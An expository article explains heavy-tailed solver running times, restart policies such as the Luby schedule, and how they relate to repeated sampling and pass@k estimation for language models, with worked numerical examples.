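# Heavy-tailed search, restart policies and repeated sampling in language models

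## Repeated attempts and random running times

Repeated sampling means giving a language model the same problem many times and keeping any answer that passes a check. Search programs that make random choices can also vary widely between runs, finishing a problem in a second on one run and taking hours on the next. For some of these solvers, the running time has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of a run exceeding a time x falls only like a power of x, so very long runs are common enough to matter. In the 1990s, computer scientists worked out when to restart such solvers. *Black-box Acceleration of Las Vegas Algorithms and Algorithmic Reverse Jensen's Inequalities* (2023) recounts that they found a restart schedule that needs no knowledge of the running times and comes within a logarithmic factor of the best expected time. Because a language model also makes random choices and often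 fails on one run and succeeds on the next, restart theory seems a natural way to explain the benefits of repeated sampling, but whether it does depends on a few distinctions that are easy to miss.

### Attempts and checkers

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it uses these probabilities to draw one at random. Each new token changes the probabilities for everything after it, so two runs from the same prompt can diverge early and produce quite different text. A setting called the temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens.

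Repeated runs at temperature 0 often differ, even though the software always takes the most likely token. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, Horace He describes sending a Qwen3 model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and getting 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and 8 as New York City. The differences came from rounding. As a server's load varies, it adds the same numbers in a different order, which slightly changes the rounded result and can change which token is chosen when two are almost equally likely.

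An attempt is one complete run of a model on a problem, starting from the original prompt with nothing carried over from earlier runs. The single-attempt success rate, p, is the probability that one attempt solves a given problem. It depends on the model, the problem and the sampling settings.

A checker, which papers usually call a "verifier", decides whether an attempt has succeeded. For code it is a set of unit tests, and for formal mathematics it is a proof-checking program. *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the prompt asks for a function that reports whether any two numbers in a list lie within some threshold of each other. The model's code compares only neighbours in the list. It passes three tests but fails the fourth, where the list is 1, 5, 1.2 and the threshold is 0.5, because the two close numbers are not adjacent. One failed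 test makes the attempt a failure, though it would have counted as a success with only the first three tests.

According to *Reasoning models*, a page in OpenAI's developer documentation, a reasoning model first generates reasoning tokens, which break down the prompt and try out several approaches, and then writes its response. The reasoning can take anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. A developer can cap the total number of tokens, and a run that hits the cap stops, possibly before any of the answer has appeared. A failed attempt may therefore produce a wrong answer or no answer.

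How long an attempt runs depends partly on chance. *Beyond the Opening* (2026) reports that on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, reasoning that opens with "Okay" or "Alright" runs substantially longer than reasoning that opens with "To" or "First". The difference remains when the researchers force each of the four openings on every question, so the opening token itself affects length and is not merely a sign of a harder question.

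### The chance of at least one success

If one attempt on a problem fails with probability 1 − p, then k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p = 0.01, at least one of a hundred attempts succeeds 63% of the time, since 0.99^100 is about 0.37. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) objects to evaluations that use the number of test cases run on a single program as the number of attempts, since twenty tests of one program are not twenty independent attempts.

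For a set of problems, pass@k is the average of the single-problem values, and the unsolved share is 1 − pass@k. The averaging has to come last. Take a set of two problems, one with p = 0.5 and one with p = 0.001:

| Attempts (k) | Problem with p = 0.5 | Problem with p = 0.001 | pass@k for the set | Formula applied to the average p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% | 25% | 25% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 1% | 50% | 94% |
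| 100 | 100% | 10% | 55% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 63% | 82% | 100% |

After ten attempts, the easy problem is almost certain to have been solved. The curve for the set then changes slowly, because nearly all further improvement depends on the hard problem. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) plotted 128 mathematics problems and 159 prompts meant to elicit harmful answers individually. They found that the chance of success approached certainty exponentially, as the single-problem formula predicts. Because the attempts share only the prompt, this result checks the arithmetic more than it reveals anything about models.

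In practice nobody knows p. An evaluator runs n attempts on a problem, counts c successes, and wants pass@k for some k no larger than n. The tempting move is to take c/n for p and put it into the formula. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's code-writing model Codex, show that this gives too low a figure on average. They use instead

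1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts, among the n on record, that contain no success. Any such group is a genuine set of k independent attempts, which fails as a whole with probability (1 − p)^k, so the share comes out right on average. Plugging in c/n amounts to drawing the k attempts with replacement, and then the same failure can come up twice.

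The bias appears even in the smallest case, n = k = 2. If p = 0.5, the true pass@2 is 0.75. The two attempts yield 0, 1 or 2 successes with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The corresponding plug-in estimates are 0, 0.75 and 1, which average 0.625, while the second formula gives 0, 1 and 1, which average 0.75. For any k above 1, the curve 1 − (1 − p)^k flattens as p rises, so overestimating p raises the plug-in estimate less than underestimating p by the same amount lowers it. Chen and colleagues ran 200 attempts per problem for k up to 100, and report that some plug-in bias remains even when n is more than five times k.

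Their test set was HumanEval, 164 hand-written Python problems. Codex solved 28.8% of them with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred. If every problem had p = 0.288, a hundred attempts would have left practically nothing unsolved. But the problems were nothing like equal. Three that the paper prints had single-attempt success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005, and at 0.005 even a hundred attempts succeed only 39% of the time. (The settings matter as well. For a smaller model in the same family the best temperature was 0.2 for one attempt and 0.8 for a hundred, since variety helps when only one attempt needs to succeed.)

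### Las Vegas algorithms and hazard rates

A Las Vegas algorithm is a randomised algorithm whose answer is always correct but whose running time is random. *Evaluating Las Vegas Algorithms* (Hoos and Stützle, 2013; first published in 1998) argues for measuring the runtime distribution, which gives, for each time t, the probability that the algorithm has solved the problem by then. The average running time is a poor substitute. Suppose runs take 100 seconds on average with a standard deviation of 100 seconds, and someone wants a time limit that gives a 99% chance of success. If they know only the mean, they need a limit of 10,000 seconds to guarantee that chance. If they also know the standard deviation, 1,100 seconds is enough, and if they know the distribution is exponential, 460 seconds is enough.

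A language model in a loop with a reliable checker is a Las Vegas algorithm, since it stops only at a correct answer, after a random number of attempts (or never, if p is zero). The model alone is not, because an attempt can end in a wrong answer. Meir and colleagues observe that, for the loop, pass@k is the probability that the number of attempts needed is at most k. Pass@k is therefore a runtime distribution with attempts as the unit of time.

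A runtime distribution is usefully described by its hazard rate of success, the chance of succeeding in the next step given no success so far. If a search tosses ten coins at every step and stops when all ten land heads, its hazard rate is 1 in 1,024 at every step. A run that has gone on all day therefore has the same expected time remaining as a new one, so restarting it neither helps nor hurts.

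Some searches can get stuck. Suppose a random choice at the start sends half of all runs into a dead end and the other half into a region where each step succeeds with probability 10%, and the two kinds of run look alike from outside. The hazard is 5% at the first step, 2.6% after ten steps without success, and 1.1% after twenty, because more and more of the runs still going are stuck. It is then better to give up and start again, since a fresh run has a hazard of 5%. Hoos and Stützle show a real case in which a local search on a hard logical formula has a chance of success that levels off at about 8%, however long the search runs.

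The hazard rate can also rise during a run, because many searches need time to get near a solution. Restarting such a search too early discards its progress.

### Two clocks

Time in repeated sampling can be measured in attempts or in tokens within an attempt. When it is measured in attempts, the hazard for any one problem is always p, as in the coin-tossing search, because each attempt starts from the same prompt and runs independently of the others. A restart policy doesn't help at this level because every attempt is already a restart.

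Inside an attempt nothing guarantees a constant hazard. Wachi, Kinoshita and colleagues (2026), in *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, set up the token clock explicitly. They let T be the number of tokens until the text first reaches a correct solution, infinite if it never does, and define the success probability under a budget of H tokens as the probability that T is at most H. The p of the attempts clock is therefore one point on the runtime distribution of the token clock, the point at the cutoff. If F is that distribution, k attempts of up to H tokens each succeed with probability

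1 − (1 − F(H))^k

and cost at most kH tokens. The same spending can buy a few long attempts or many short ones, and the shape of F decides which is better. Wachi and colleagues assume that T has a finite mean and variance on the problems they treat. This rules out the heaviest tails at the start, so their theory leaves open whether such tails occur. T is also something of an idealisation, since a model can stop at a wrong answer with most of its budget unspent.

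There is some evidence that attempts get stuck. *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used another language model to judge 484 errors made by four reasoning models on hard maths problems. In 89% of them, the judge found a trap, meaning an early wrong commitment that later checking and second thoughts failed to undo. About 44% of the traps fell in the first fifth of the reasoning. This pattern is consistent with a falling hazard, but failures alone cannot establish one, because that also requires knowing when the successful attempts succeeded and how many attempts were still running at each point.

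### Two sources of spread

Results also vary for two different reasons: chance on one problem, and differences between problems. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the variation from chance prediction noise and the variation from the choice of questions data noise. When a score is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, they add up as

total variance = variance of p across problems + average of p(1 − p).

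For the two-problem set in the table, the total variance is 0.188, of which 0.126 comes from chance and 0.062 from the difference between the problems. If each problem instead gets ten attempts and scores 1 if any of them succeeds, the difference between the problems makes up 98% of the variance, because repeated attempts remove most of the variation due to chance. The balance also depends on the sampling temperature. Comparing models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Wang found that prediction noise dominated at temperature 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, with about the same total.

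Combining variation between problems with variation between runs on the same problem can produce a falling hazard even when no run gets stuck. Hoos and Stützle ran a solver on 100 random logical formulas, looking for true-or-false values that satisfy each one. For single formulas of this type, the running time was close to exponential, so no cutoff was better than any other. The curve averaged over all 100 formulas had an apparent optimal cutoff at about 750 steps, but only because of a bias towards the easy formulas.

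The same thing happens with repeated attempts at a problem. If we draw one of the table's two problems at random, the first attempt succeeds with probability 25%. After ten failures, the eleventh attempt succeeds with probability 0.15%, because the problem is probably the hard one. The calculation is the same as for the search with the dead end, but restarting doesn't help here. A restarted search may avoid the dead end, while a new attempt at a hard problem is as likely to fail as the last one.

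So a success rate that declines over attempts is not in itself evidence that the solver theory applies. Across many problems, the share still unsolved after k attempts often falls like a power of k, much as the tail of a heavy-tailed solver's running time does, but the two similar curves may have different causes. If the slow decline comes from differences between problems, restart theory explains none of it when time is measured in attempts. The theory could still matter when time is measured in tokens, provided that the hazard of success on a single problem falls as an attempt goes on.

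## Heavy-tailed running times in combinatorial search

One can test whether the hazard of success falls during a single run by running a program many times on the same problem and timing each run. In the late 1990s, computer scientists did this for combinatorial search, in which a program looks for values of many variables that together satisfy a list of constraints.

Many of the solvers in *Heavy-Tailed Phenomena in Satisfiability and Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Gomes, Selman and colleagues, 2000) worked by backtracking. A backtracking solver sets variables one at a time and checks the constraints as it goes. When a variable has no permissible value left, the solver undoes its latest choice and tries the next value. Each such step is a backtrack, and the number of backtracks serves as the running time. A rule of thumb, called a heuristic, picks the variable to set next. When the heuristic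 scored several choices equally, or nearly so, the solvers in the paper picked one of them at random. The randomness changes only the order of the search. The solver still keeps track of the values it has tried, so a run that goes on long enough finds a solution if there is one.

### What a heavy tail does to an average

Gomes and colleagues call a running time X heavy-tailed if, for large x,

P(X > x) ~ C·x^(−α), with 0 < α < 2,

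where C is a positive constant and ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1. The smaller the tail exponent α, the heavier the tail. Making x ten times larger divides the probability by 10^α, however large x already is. The familiar bell curve behaves quite differently. A standard normal variable exceeds 5 about three times in ten million, while a standard Lévy variable, which has α = 0.5, exceeds 5 in 35% of draws.

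The mean of a positive quantity equals the area under the curve P(X > x). If that curve falls like x^(−α), the area, and therefore the mean, is infinite when α is at or below 1. The variance depends on the area under x·P(X > x), which is infinite for every α below 2. A tail exponent α between 1 and 2 therefore gives a finite mean and an infinite variance.

When running times have an infinite mean, the average of the observed times keeps climbing as runs accumulate, with a jump at each new record. Suppose the number of steps X in a run satisfies P(X > x) = x^(−1/2) for all x above 1. The median is 4, and a modest number of runs is enough to estimate it. Among 100 runs, the longest typically takes around 10,000 steps, because one run in a hundred exceeds that length, and this run alone adds about 100 to the average. Among 10,000 runs, the longest takes around 100 million steps and adds about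 10,000.

Even a coin-tossing walk has a tail of this kind. If a walker steps left or right with equal probability, half of all walks first return to the start after two steps, but 1% take more than 5,000. The walker is certain to return eventually, but the expected return time is infinite.

### Ten thousand runs on one instance

One of the test problems, which the papers call quasigroup completion, was to complete a partly filled Latin square, a grid in which every symbol appears exactly once in each row and each column. Gomes and colleagues ran a randomised solver 10,000 times on a single grid of 11 rows with 30% of its cells filled in. Half the runs needed at most 1 backtrack, but 0.5% were unfinished after 100,000 backtracks. As the runs accumulated, the mean number of backtracks kept fluctuating erratically, while the median soon settled at 1.

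A school timetabling problem showed the same pattern on a larger scale. Of 10,000 runs, 80% finished within 1,000 backtracks and 5% were unfinished after 1,000,000. The unfinished share fell by a factor of 4, from 20% to 5%, while the number of backtracks grew by a factor of 1,000, which gives a rough estimate for α of about 0.2. The researchers estimated 0.219 by fitting roughly the slowest 30% of the runs. They estimated 0.466 for the Latin square, and all eight of their published estimates lie between 0.10 and 0.67, low enough for an infinite mean.

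With a power-law tail, the hazard of success after x steps is α/x, so it halves whenever the run doubles in length. At α = 0.466, a run that has taken 1,000 backtracks has a 28% chance of finishing before it reaches 2,000, and a run that has taken 50,000 has the same chance of finishing before it reaches 100,000. The longer a run has lasted, the longer it is likely to continue, which is why restarting can remove the tail.

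These means are all technically finite, because a backtracking solver can't take longer than it needs to explore every possibility. But this limit grows exponentially with the size of the problem, and runs rarely get near it in practice. Gomes and colleagues usually stopped runs at 1,000,000 backtracks. With a tail this heavy, an average over such runs depends mostly on the cutoff.

Gomes and colleagues used the same instance for every run to separate random variation between runs from differences between instances. Earlier researchers had noticed that collections of mostly easy problems contained a few that took a solver exceptionally long. In 1994, Hogg and Williams reported a heavy tail of this sort, using a solver with no randomness on many different instances. When Gomes and colleagues added a little randomness, some runs solved the slow problems quickly, and repeated runs on a single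 problem produced the same heavy tail as the whole collection. The difficulty came from the combination of a problem and a particular sequence of choices, rather than from the problem alone, as it had been natural to conclude from the earlier results.

*Restart method and exponential acceleration of random 3-SAT instances resolutions* compares many runs of a backtracking solver on one random logical formula with single runs on many formulas. The two histograms of running times look alike, so a histogram alone can't show whether the variation comes from the solver's random choices or from differences between formulas.

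### From two exponentials to a power law

Suppose the solver fills a cell of the Latin square with a symbol that makes the grid impossible to complete. No rule is broken yet, so the solver carries on filling cells. When it reaches a contradiction, it backtracks by undoing its latest choice first, so it has to rule out every combination of later choices before it returns to the bad one. In the tree of possible choices, these combinations form a subtree that contains no solution, and the work of exhausting it grows exponentially with its depth.

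Most bad choices lead to a contradiction quickly, so deep solution-free subtrees are rare. In *Statistical Regimes Across Constrainedness Regions* (2005), Gomes, Fernández and colleagues ran their solvers at least 10,000 times on each random constraint problem, with no cutoff, and recorded the depths of the solution-free subtrees the solvers entered. On the heavy-tailed instances, the frequency of these subtrees fell exponentially with depth.

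These two exponentials together produce a power law. Let the probability of meeting a subtree of depth N be proportional to e^(−rN), and let the cost of exhausting it be g^N steps. The run then takes more than x steps if g^N > x, which means that N is greater than ln x / ln g. The probability of meeting a subtree at least that deep is proportional to

e^(−r·ln x / ln g) = x^(−r / ln g).

The running time therefore has a power-law tail with α = r / ln g. The calculation gives a lower bound on the tail, because it counts only one subtree and a real run may have to exhaust several.

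In one of the paper's instances, with 17 variables that could each take 8 values, r was 0.61 and g was 4. Each extra level of depth made a subtree take four times as long to search but only 46% less likely to occur. Each level therefore adds about 2.2 times as much to the expected running time as the level before, and the total keeps growing down to the deepest level. If depth were unlimited, the mean would be infinite whenever search time grew faster with depth than the probability shrank. The formula predicts α = 0.439 for this instance, and a direct fit to the running times gave 0.443. For a second instance the two figures were 0.26 and 0.27. The agreement is close for such a simple model, but the paper makes the detailed comparison for only these two instances.

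### Backdoors

Deep subtrees explain the long runs, but it is less obvious why other runs on the same problem are so short. Gomes and colleagues suggested in 2000 that a few critical variables largely determine the rest. In scheduling, for example, once the difficult tasks have been assigned slots, the others are often easy to place.

Williams, Gomes and Selman (2003) made this idea precise in *Backdoors To Typical Case Complexity*. They define backdoors relative to a sub-solver, a polynomial-time procedure that either settles a problem or declines it. A set of variables is a backdoor if at least one assignment of values to them leaves a problem for which the sub-solver finds a solution. It is a strong backdoor if, for every assignment, the sub-solver can settle the remaining problem, either by finding a solution or by proving that none exists.

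To measure backdoors in practice, the researchers recorded the variables that a randomised solver set before simplification alone could complete the solution. In logistics.d, a problem about moving packages by truck and aeroplane, 12 variables out of 6,783 were enough. A circuit-design problem needed 53 out of 8,704. These are the smallest sets the solver happened to use, so smaller ones may exist. Twelve true-or-false variables have only 4,096 combinations of values, so a solver that started with the right twelve would finish quickly.

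The solver isn't told which variables are in the backdoor, and finding a small backdoor is in general a hard problem itself. But its heuristic favours variables that simplify the problem, so it tends to pick ones in the backdoor. If these come first and receive the right values, the run ends almost at once. Otherwise, the solver may spend a very long time on variables that matter little. Williams and colleagues prove that if the backdoor is small enough and the heuristic picks a backdoor variable with a constant probability, the tail of the running time is at least as heavy as a power law.

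### Where the tails disappear

Even backtracking solvers don't always have heavy-tailed running times. In the 2005 experiments, Gomes and colleagues varied how many pairs of values the constraints ruled out. For the problems with 17 variables, the tail followed a power law when roughly 5% to 9% of pairs were forbidden, and fell off exponentially when more were forbidden. Every run on a tightly constrained instance has to search a lot, so the runs are all long and about the same length. More efficient solvers still had heavy tails at levels of constraint where less efficient ones did not.

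The longest runs sometimes occurred on the easier instances. When constraints are loose, a solver that has made a bad choice encounters few contradictions that would cut its search short, so the subtree it has to exhaust can be larger than any in a tightly constrained problem.

Cohen and Beck (2018), in *Fat- and Heavy-Tailed Behavior in Satisficing Planning*, found the same pattern in a different kind of search. Their program planned deliveries by trucks with limited fuel, and they ran it 1,000 times on one instance at each fuel level. With just enough fuel, long runs were rare and the average run length settled quickly. With three times as much fuel, α was about 0.82 and the average did not settle. With five times as much, the problem was becoming easy on every run and the heavy tail was fading.

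In the 2000 experiments, running times were not heavy-tailed for problems without a solution. This makes sense because a solver has to rule out every possibility before it can report that there is no solution, however lucky its early choices are.

Many modern solvers are clause-learning solvers, which turn each failure into a new constraint and keep these constraints when they restart. *Towards a Complexity-theoretic Understanding of Restarts in SAT solvers* (2020) argues that the heavy-tail explanation of restarts does not apply to such solvers, because they do not start from scratch on each run. Their running times still vary a great deal. *Too much information* (2022) describes these times with Weibull distributions whose tails fall more slowly than an exponential but faster than any power of x, so the tails are not heavy in the sense used here.

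### Local search and the lognormal distribution

A local search solver starts with random values for all the variables and then changes them one at a time, usually in ways that reduce the number of violated constraints. It doesn't explore a tree, so it can't get stuck in a subtree. Gomes and colleagues ran Walksat, a local search solver, on a logistics problem for which their backtracking solver had heavy-tailed running times, and found that Walksat's running times were not heavy-tailed.

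Later work found that the running times of local search can still vary more than they would under an exponential distribution. Arbelaez, Truchet and Codognet (2013), in *Using Sequential Runtime Distributions for the Parallel Speedup Prediction*, ran two solvers 500 times on each of a small set of formulas. Near the point where random formulas switch from mostly solvable to mostly unsolvable, the running times were close to lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. On one of these formulas, the solver Sparrow took 794 seconds on average, and its longest run took about six times as long. The table below shows the share of runs that exceed various multiples of the median under three distributions. The lognormal and the power law are set to agree in the first two rows.

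| Running time | Exponential | Lognormal | Power law (α = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The median | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 times the median | 0.1% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 100 times the median | practically 0 | 1.1% | 3.1% |
| 1,000 times the median | practically 0 | 0.03% | 0.8% |

All moments of a lognormal distribution are finite, so the average running time converges as the number of runs grows. But the lognormal and the power law differ clearly only in the longest runs, and small experiments contain few of those.

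This limits what we can conclude from the largest of these studies, *The Potential of Restarts for ProbSAT* (Lorenz and Nickerl, 2019), which ran a local search solver 300 times on each of 1,632 formulas and tested which distributions fitted the running times. The Weibull passed on 94% of the formulas, a family that includes power laws on 85%, the lognormal on 78% and the exponential on only 52%, so many formulas were compatible with the first three. The tails were still mild enough that restarting at the best fixed cutoff for each formula would have made the solver only 1.39 times as fast on average.

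Wörz and Lorenz (2021) report a much closer lognormal fit, but to a different quantity. They took a formula, made 5,000 versions of it by adding constraints that it already implied, and ran a solver 100 times on each version. The lognormal describes the 5,000 averages. Averaging over 100 runs removes most of the variation due to luck, so the fit shows how much the difficulty depends on the way the formula is written. In the full version, *Towards an Understanding of Long-Tailed Runtimes of SLS Algorithms* (2022), they replace the lognormal with a closely related family, the Johnson SB distributions.

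### Lucky short runs

On hard problems, short runs can be the exception. Gomes and colleagues found this in 2000 when scheduling a 16-team sports tournament. The median run took over 2,000,000 backtracks, but about 1% of runs took fewer than 10,000. On logistics.d, the problem with the 12-variable backdoor, 70% of runs took more than 100,000 backtracks and about 2% finished within 200. The researchers did not consider the left-hand tails of these distributions, where the short runs fall, thick enough to call heavy, but they conjectured that very hard problems might have heavy left-hand tails.

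Two of them returned to the question much later, in a search guided by neural networks. Feng, Gomes and Selman studied Sokoban in *Left Heavy Tails and the Effectiveness of the Policy and Value Networks* (2022). In this puzzle, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares in a maze, and a careless push can make the puzzle impossible. One network estimated which move was best and another how far away the solution was. The researchers made the search random by switching off a random 30% of the units in certain layers of the network. They ran it 200 times on each puzzle, with a limit of 300,000 positions per run.

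The researchers counted a puzzle as left-heavy if over 90% of runs failed and the successful ones were short, and as right-heavy if under 10% failed and the successful ones were short. Among the puzzles used to train the networks, the two types were about equally common, and most puzzles belonged to neither. Among 137 harder puzzles that a specialised solver could not solve in two hours, right-heavy puzzles were much rarer and left-heavy ones more common.

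To explain this, Feng and colleagues propose that a solution passes through a few critical positions. A wrong move at any of them leads into an exponentially large dead end, while mistakes elsewhere add little time. Suppose a puzzle of size n has log₂ n critical positions, and the search has an even chance of choosing correctly at each. A run then gets all of them right with probability (1/2)^(log₂ n) = 1/n. For large n, almost every run takes exponentially long if left to finish, but it takes only about n short runs on average to get a success.

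As evidence, the researchers counted the dead-end subtrees in searches of 300 solved puzzles. The counts fell roughly as a power of subtree size, which fits the idea that only a few positions are critical. But the count pools all 300 puzzles, so differences between puzzles may explain part of the pattern. It also does not test the model's assumption that the number of critical positions grows with the logarithm of a puzzle's size.

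## When restarting helps, and the Luby schedule

When running times vary this much, we have to decide how long to let a solver run before restarting it. Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman showed in *Optimal Speedup of Las Vegas Algorithms* (1993) that if we know the distribution of running times, the best policy is to use the same cutoff for every run. If we don't know it, we can use their schedule of short and long cutoffs, now called the Luby schedule. The theory assumes that every run starts from scratch, independently of the others, and that the solver recognises a correct answer at once.

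If a solver's runs take 10 steps with probability 0.2 and 10,000 steps otherwise, it needs 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 10,000 = 8,002 steps on average without restarts.

### The cost of a fixed cutoff

Let T be the number of steps a run needs if nobody interrupts it, and let q(t) be the probability that T is at most t. With a cutoff of t, a run takes T or t steps, whichever is smaller. It always takes the first step, takes the second if T is more than 1, the third if T is more than 2, and so on up to step t. Adding up the probabilities of taking each step gives an average of t − Σ q(t′) steps per run, where the sum covers all t′ below t.

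Let ℓ(t) be the expected total time with cutoff t. After a failed run the solver is back where it started, with expected time ℓ(t) still to go, so

ℓ(t) = t − Σ q(t′) + (1 − q(t))·ℓ(t).

Solving for ℓ(t) gives

ℓ(t) = (t − Σ q(t′)) / q(t).

The numerator is the average number of steps in one run, and 1/q(t) is the average number of runs. For a language model with a reliable checker, tokens can replace steps.

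In the example, a run with a cutoff of 10 always takes 10 steps and succeeds with probability 0.2, so the expected total is 50 steps. A longer cutoff makes every failed run longer and doesn't raise the chance of success until it reaches 10,000.

| Cutoff | Expected steps |
|---|---|
| 9 or less | infinite |
| 10 | 50 |
| 20 | 90 |
| 100 | 410 |
| 1,000 | 4,010 |
| 9,999 | 40,006 |
| 10,000, or no cutoff | 8,002 |

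Any cutoff from 10 to 1,997 steps is faster than never restarting. The ideal cutoff is 10. With a cutoff of 9 the solver never finishes, while a cutoff of 20 takes less than twice as long as the ideal. Among cutoffs that let the solver finish, the worst is 9,999, which abandons every slow run one step before the end and takes five times as long as never restarting.

### Why no other policy does better

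Ashur and Har-Peled (2025), in *Quickly Avoiding a Random Catastrophe*, give a short argument for using the same cutoff on every run. The runs are independent and the solver already knows the distribution, so the second run starts in the same situation as the first, and so does every later run. The same cutoff is therefore best for all of them.

A slightly longer argument also covers policies that suspend runs and resume them later, or switch back and forth between several. Pick one run, and hold the running times of all the others fixed. The chosen run can then receive at most some fixed number of steps, c, before the solver drops it for good or another run succeeds. On average the solver spends c − Σ q(t′) steps on it, now summing over t′ below c, and the run solves the problem with probability q(c). By the formula for ℓ, this average cost is the same as

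q(c)·ℓ(c).

The expected total time is the sum of these times over all runs, averaged over the values that c can take. Since exactly one run solves the problem, the probabilities q(c), averaged in the same way, add up to 1. The expected time of any policy is therefore a weighted average of values of ℓ, so it can't be less than L, the smallest value of ℓ. (Runs too short to have any chance of success add time but no weight, so they only increase the expected time.) In the example L is 50, so suspending and resuming runs can't bring the expected time below 50.

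A policy with random cutoffs can't beat L either. Pal and Reuveni (2016) prove this for continuous-time processes in *First Passage Under Restart*. There too, the expected time with a random cutoff is an average of the expected times with fixed cutoffs.

The result depends on knowing the distribution for the problem at hand. Suppose that half of all problems behave like the example, that the other half take 10,000 steps on every run, and that we can't tell which kind we have. A fixed cutoff of 10 steps never solves the second kind. But each failure makes it more likely that the problem is of the second kind. After 24 failures at 10 steps, that probability is 99.5%, and the solver should let the next run finish. So when problems differ, the best cutoff can change as failures accumulate.

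### When a cutoff helps

A restart policy with cutoff t abandons any run still going after t steps and starts a new one. This lowers the expected time exactly when a run that has lasted t steps has longer left, on average, than a new run would take. Lorenz (2017), in *Runtime Distributions and Criteria for Restarts*, credits this condition to van Moorsel and Wolter.

Restarting at any cutoff lowers the mean time to success if the hazard rate of success falls throughout a run, and raises it if the hazard rate rises throughout. *Mean-performance of sharp restart I* (Eliazar and Reuveni, 2020) shows that the exponential distribution, whose hazard rate is constant, is the only one for which no cutoff changes the mean.

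The hazard can also rise and then fall, for instance when a search takes time to get going but can later get stuck. Eliazar and Reuveni give the example of a run that lasts longer than t with probability 1/(1 + t²), in continuous time. Its hazard rises until t = 1 and falls afterwards. Without restarts, the mean is 1.57. Cutoffs above 1 reduce it, and the best, at about 2.33, brings it down to 1.38. Cutoffs below 1 increase it, to 2.32 with a cutoff of 0.5 and to about 10 with a cutoff of 0.1. The best cutoff therefore saves 12%, while one that is too short can make the mean several times longer.

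At the best cutoff in this example, the hazard is 0.72, which is 1 divided by 1.38. This is expected because, under the best policy, the solver succeeds at an average rate of 1/L per unit of time. It should continue the current run while the hazard is above that rate and restart once the hazard drops below it for good.

When the hazard falls from the start, the formula gives a cutoff of zero. This happened with some of the distributions Lorenz and Nickerl fitted to solver data. Since no real solver finishes instantly, they shifted the fitted curves to allow for a minimum running time, which gave sensible cutoffs.

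### Rules that need less information

Estimating a hazard rate takes many runs, but a simpler test uses only the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the running time. If σ is larger than μ, some cutoff is sure to help. The test comes from the physics of stochastic resetting, which studies random processes that return to their starting point from time to time, such as a diffusing particle that restarts its search for a target.

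To see why, imagine one run after another without end, and look in at a random moment. Long runs take up more of the time, so the moment is more likely to fall in one of them. The run in progress has on average

(μ² + σ²) / (2μ)

still to go. If σ is larger than μ, this is more than μ. There must then be some age at which a run has, on average, more than μ to go, and restarting at that age helps.

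The converse is false, because restarting can bring large gains even when the standard deviation is low. In the 10-or-10,000 example σ is 3,996, half the mean, yet a cutoff of 10 makes the solver 160 times as fast. A small share of very quick runs makes this gain possible but hardly affects the standard deviation.

Lorenz gives another test: restarts help if the median is below half the mean. The example fails this test too, since its median is 10,000 steps. But the same reasoning works for any share of runs, not just half. If a share p of runs finishes within t steps, restarting after every t steps takes at most t/p steps on average, because each run takes at most t steps and the average number of runs needed is 1/p. So a cutoff of t helps whenever t/p is below the mean without restarts. In the example, t/p is 10/0.2 = 50, far below the mean of 8,002.

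Heavy tails guarantee that some cutoff helps, and so does the weaker property of being long-tailed. A running time is long-tailed if, for any fixed period, a run that has lasted long enough is almost certain to last that much longer. Power-law and lognormal distributions are both long-tailed. Wörz and Lorenz prove that restarts help for every long-tailed distribution under mild smoothness conditions. If the mean is infinite, restarting at any cutoff that gives a run some chance of success makes the expected total time finite. If the mean is finite, the hazard falls towards zero, so the expected remaining time of a run that has lasted long enough is greater than that of a fresh run.

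Restarting greatly reduces the expected total time when the mean length of a single run is infinite. Under the power law from the discussion of heavy tails, a run exceeds x steps with probability x^(−1/2). If time is treated as continuous, the best cutoff is about 3, which reduces the expected total from infinity to 5.8 steps. Even a cutoff of 10,000 gives an expected total of 201. Restarting also removes the heavy tail, because the probability that n runs in a row fail falls exponentially in n.

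Restarting can gain almost nothing when running times follow a lognormal distribution. Lorenz calculates that the gain stays marginal until the standard deviation of the logarithm of the running time reaches about 0.8, where about 2% of runs take more than five times the median. In theory some cutoff always helps, but when the standard deviation is small, that cutoff is so long that few runs reach it.

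### Building the Luby schedule

Someone who doesn't know the distribution might double the cutoff after every failure. Ashur and Har-Peled prove that this can be arbitrarily slower than the best policy. In the example, each run with a cutoff from 16 up to 8,192 fails with probability 0.8, and the next run can last twice as long, so each further run adds about 1.6 times as many expected steps as the one before. Doubling takes about 3,200 steps on average because the slow runs end after 10,000 steps. If they never ended, the expected time would be infinite.

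The Luby schedule avoids this by returning again and again to short cutoffs:

1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, …

The sequence is extended by repeating everything up to the latest new power of two, then adding the next power of two. After the first 4, for example, the same seven cutoffs repeat, followed by an 8. Ashur and Har-Peled produce the same sequence by counting up from 1 and listing the powers of two that divide each number, smallest first. The number 1 gives 1, the number 2 gives 1, 2, the number 3 gives 1, and the number 4 gives 1, 2, 4.

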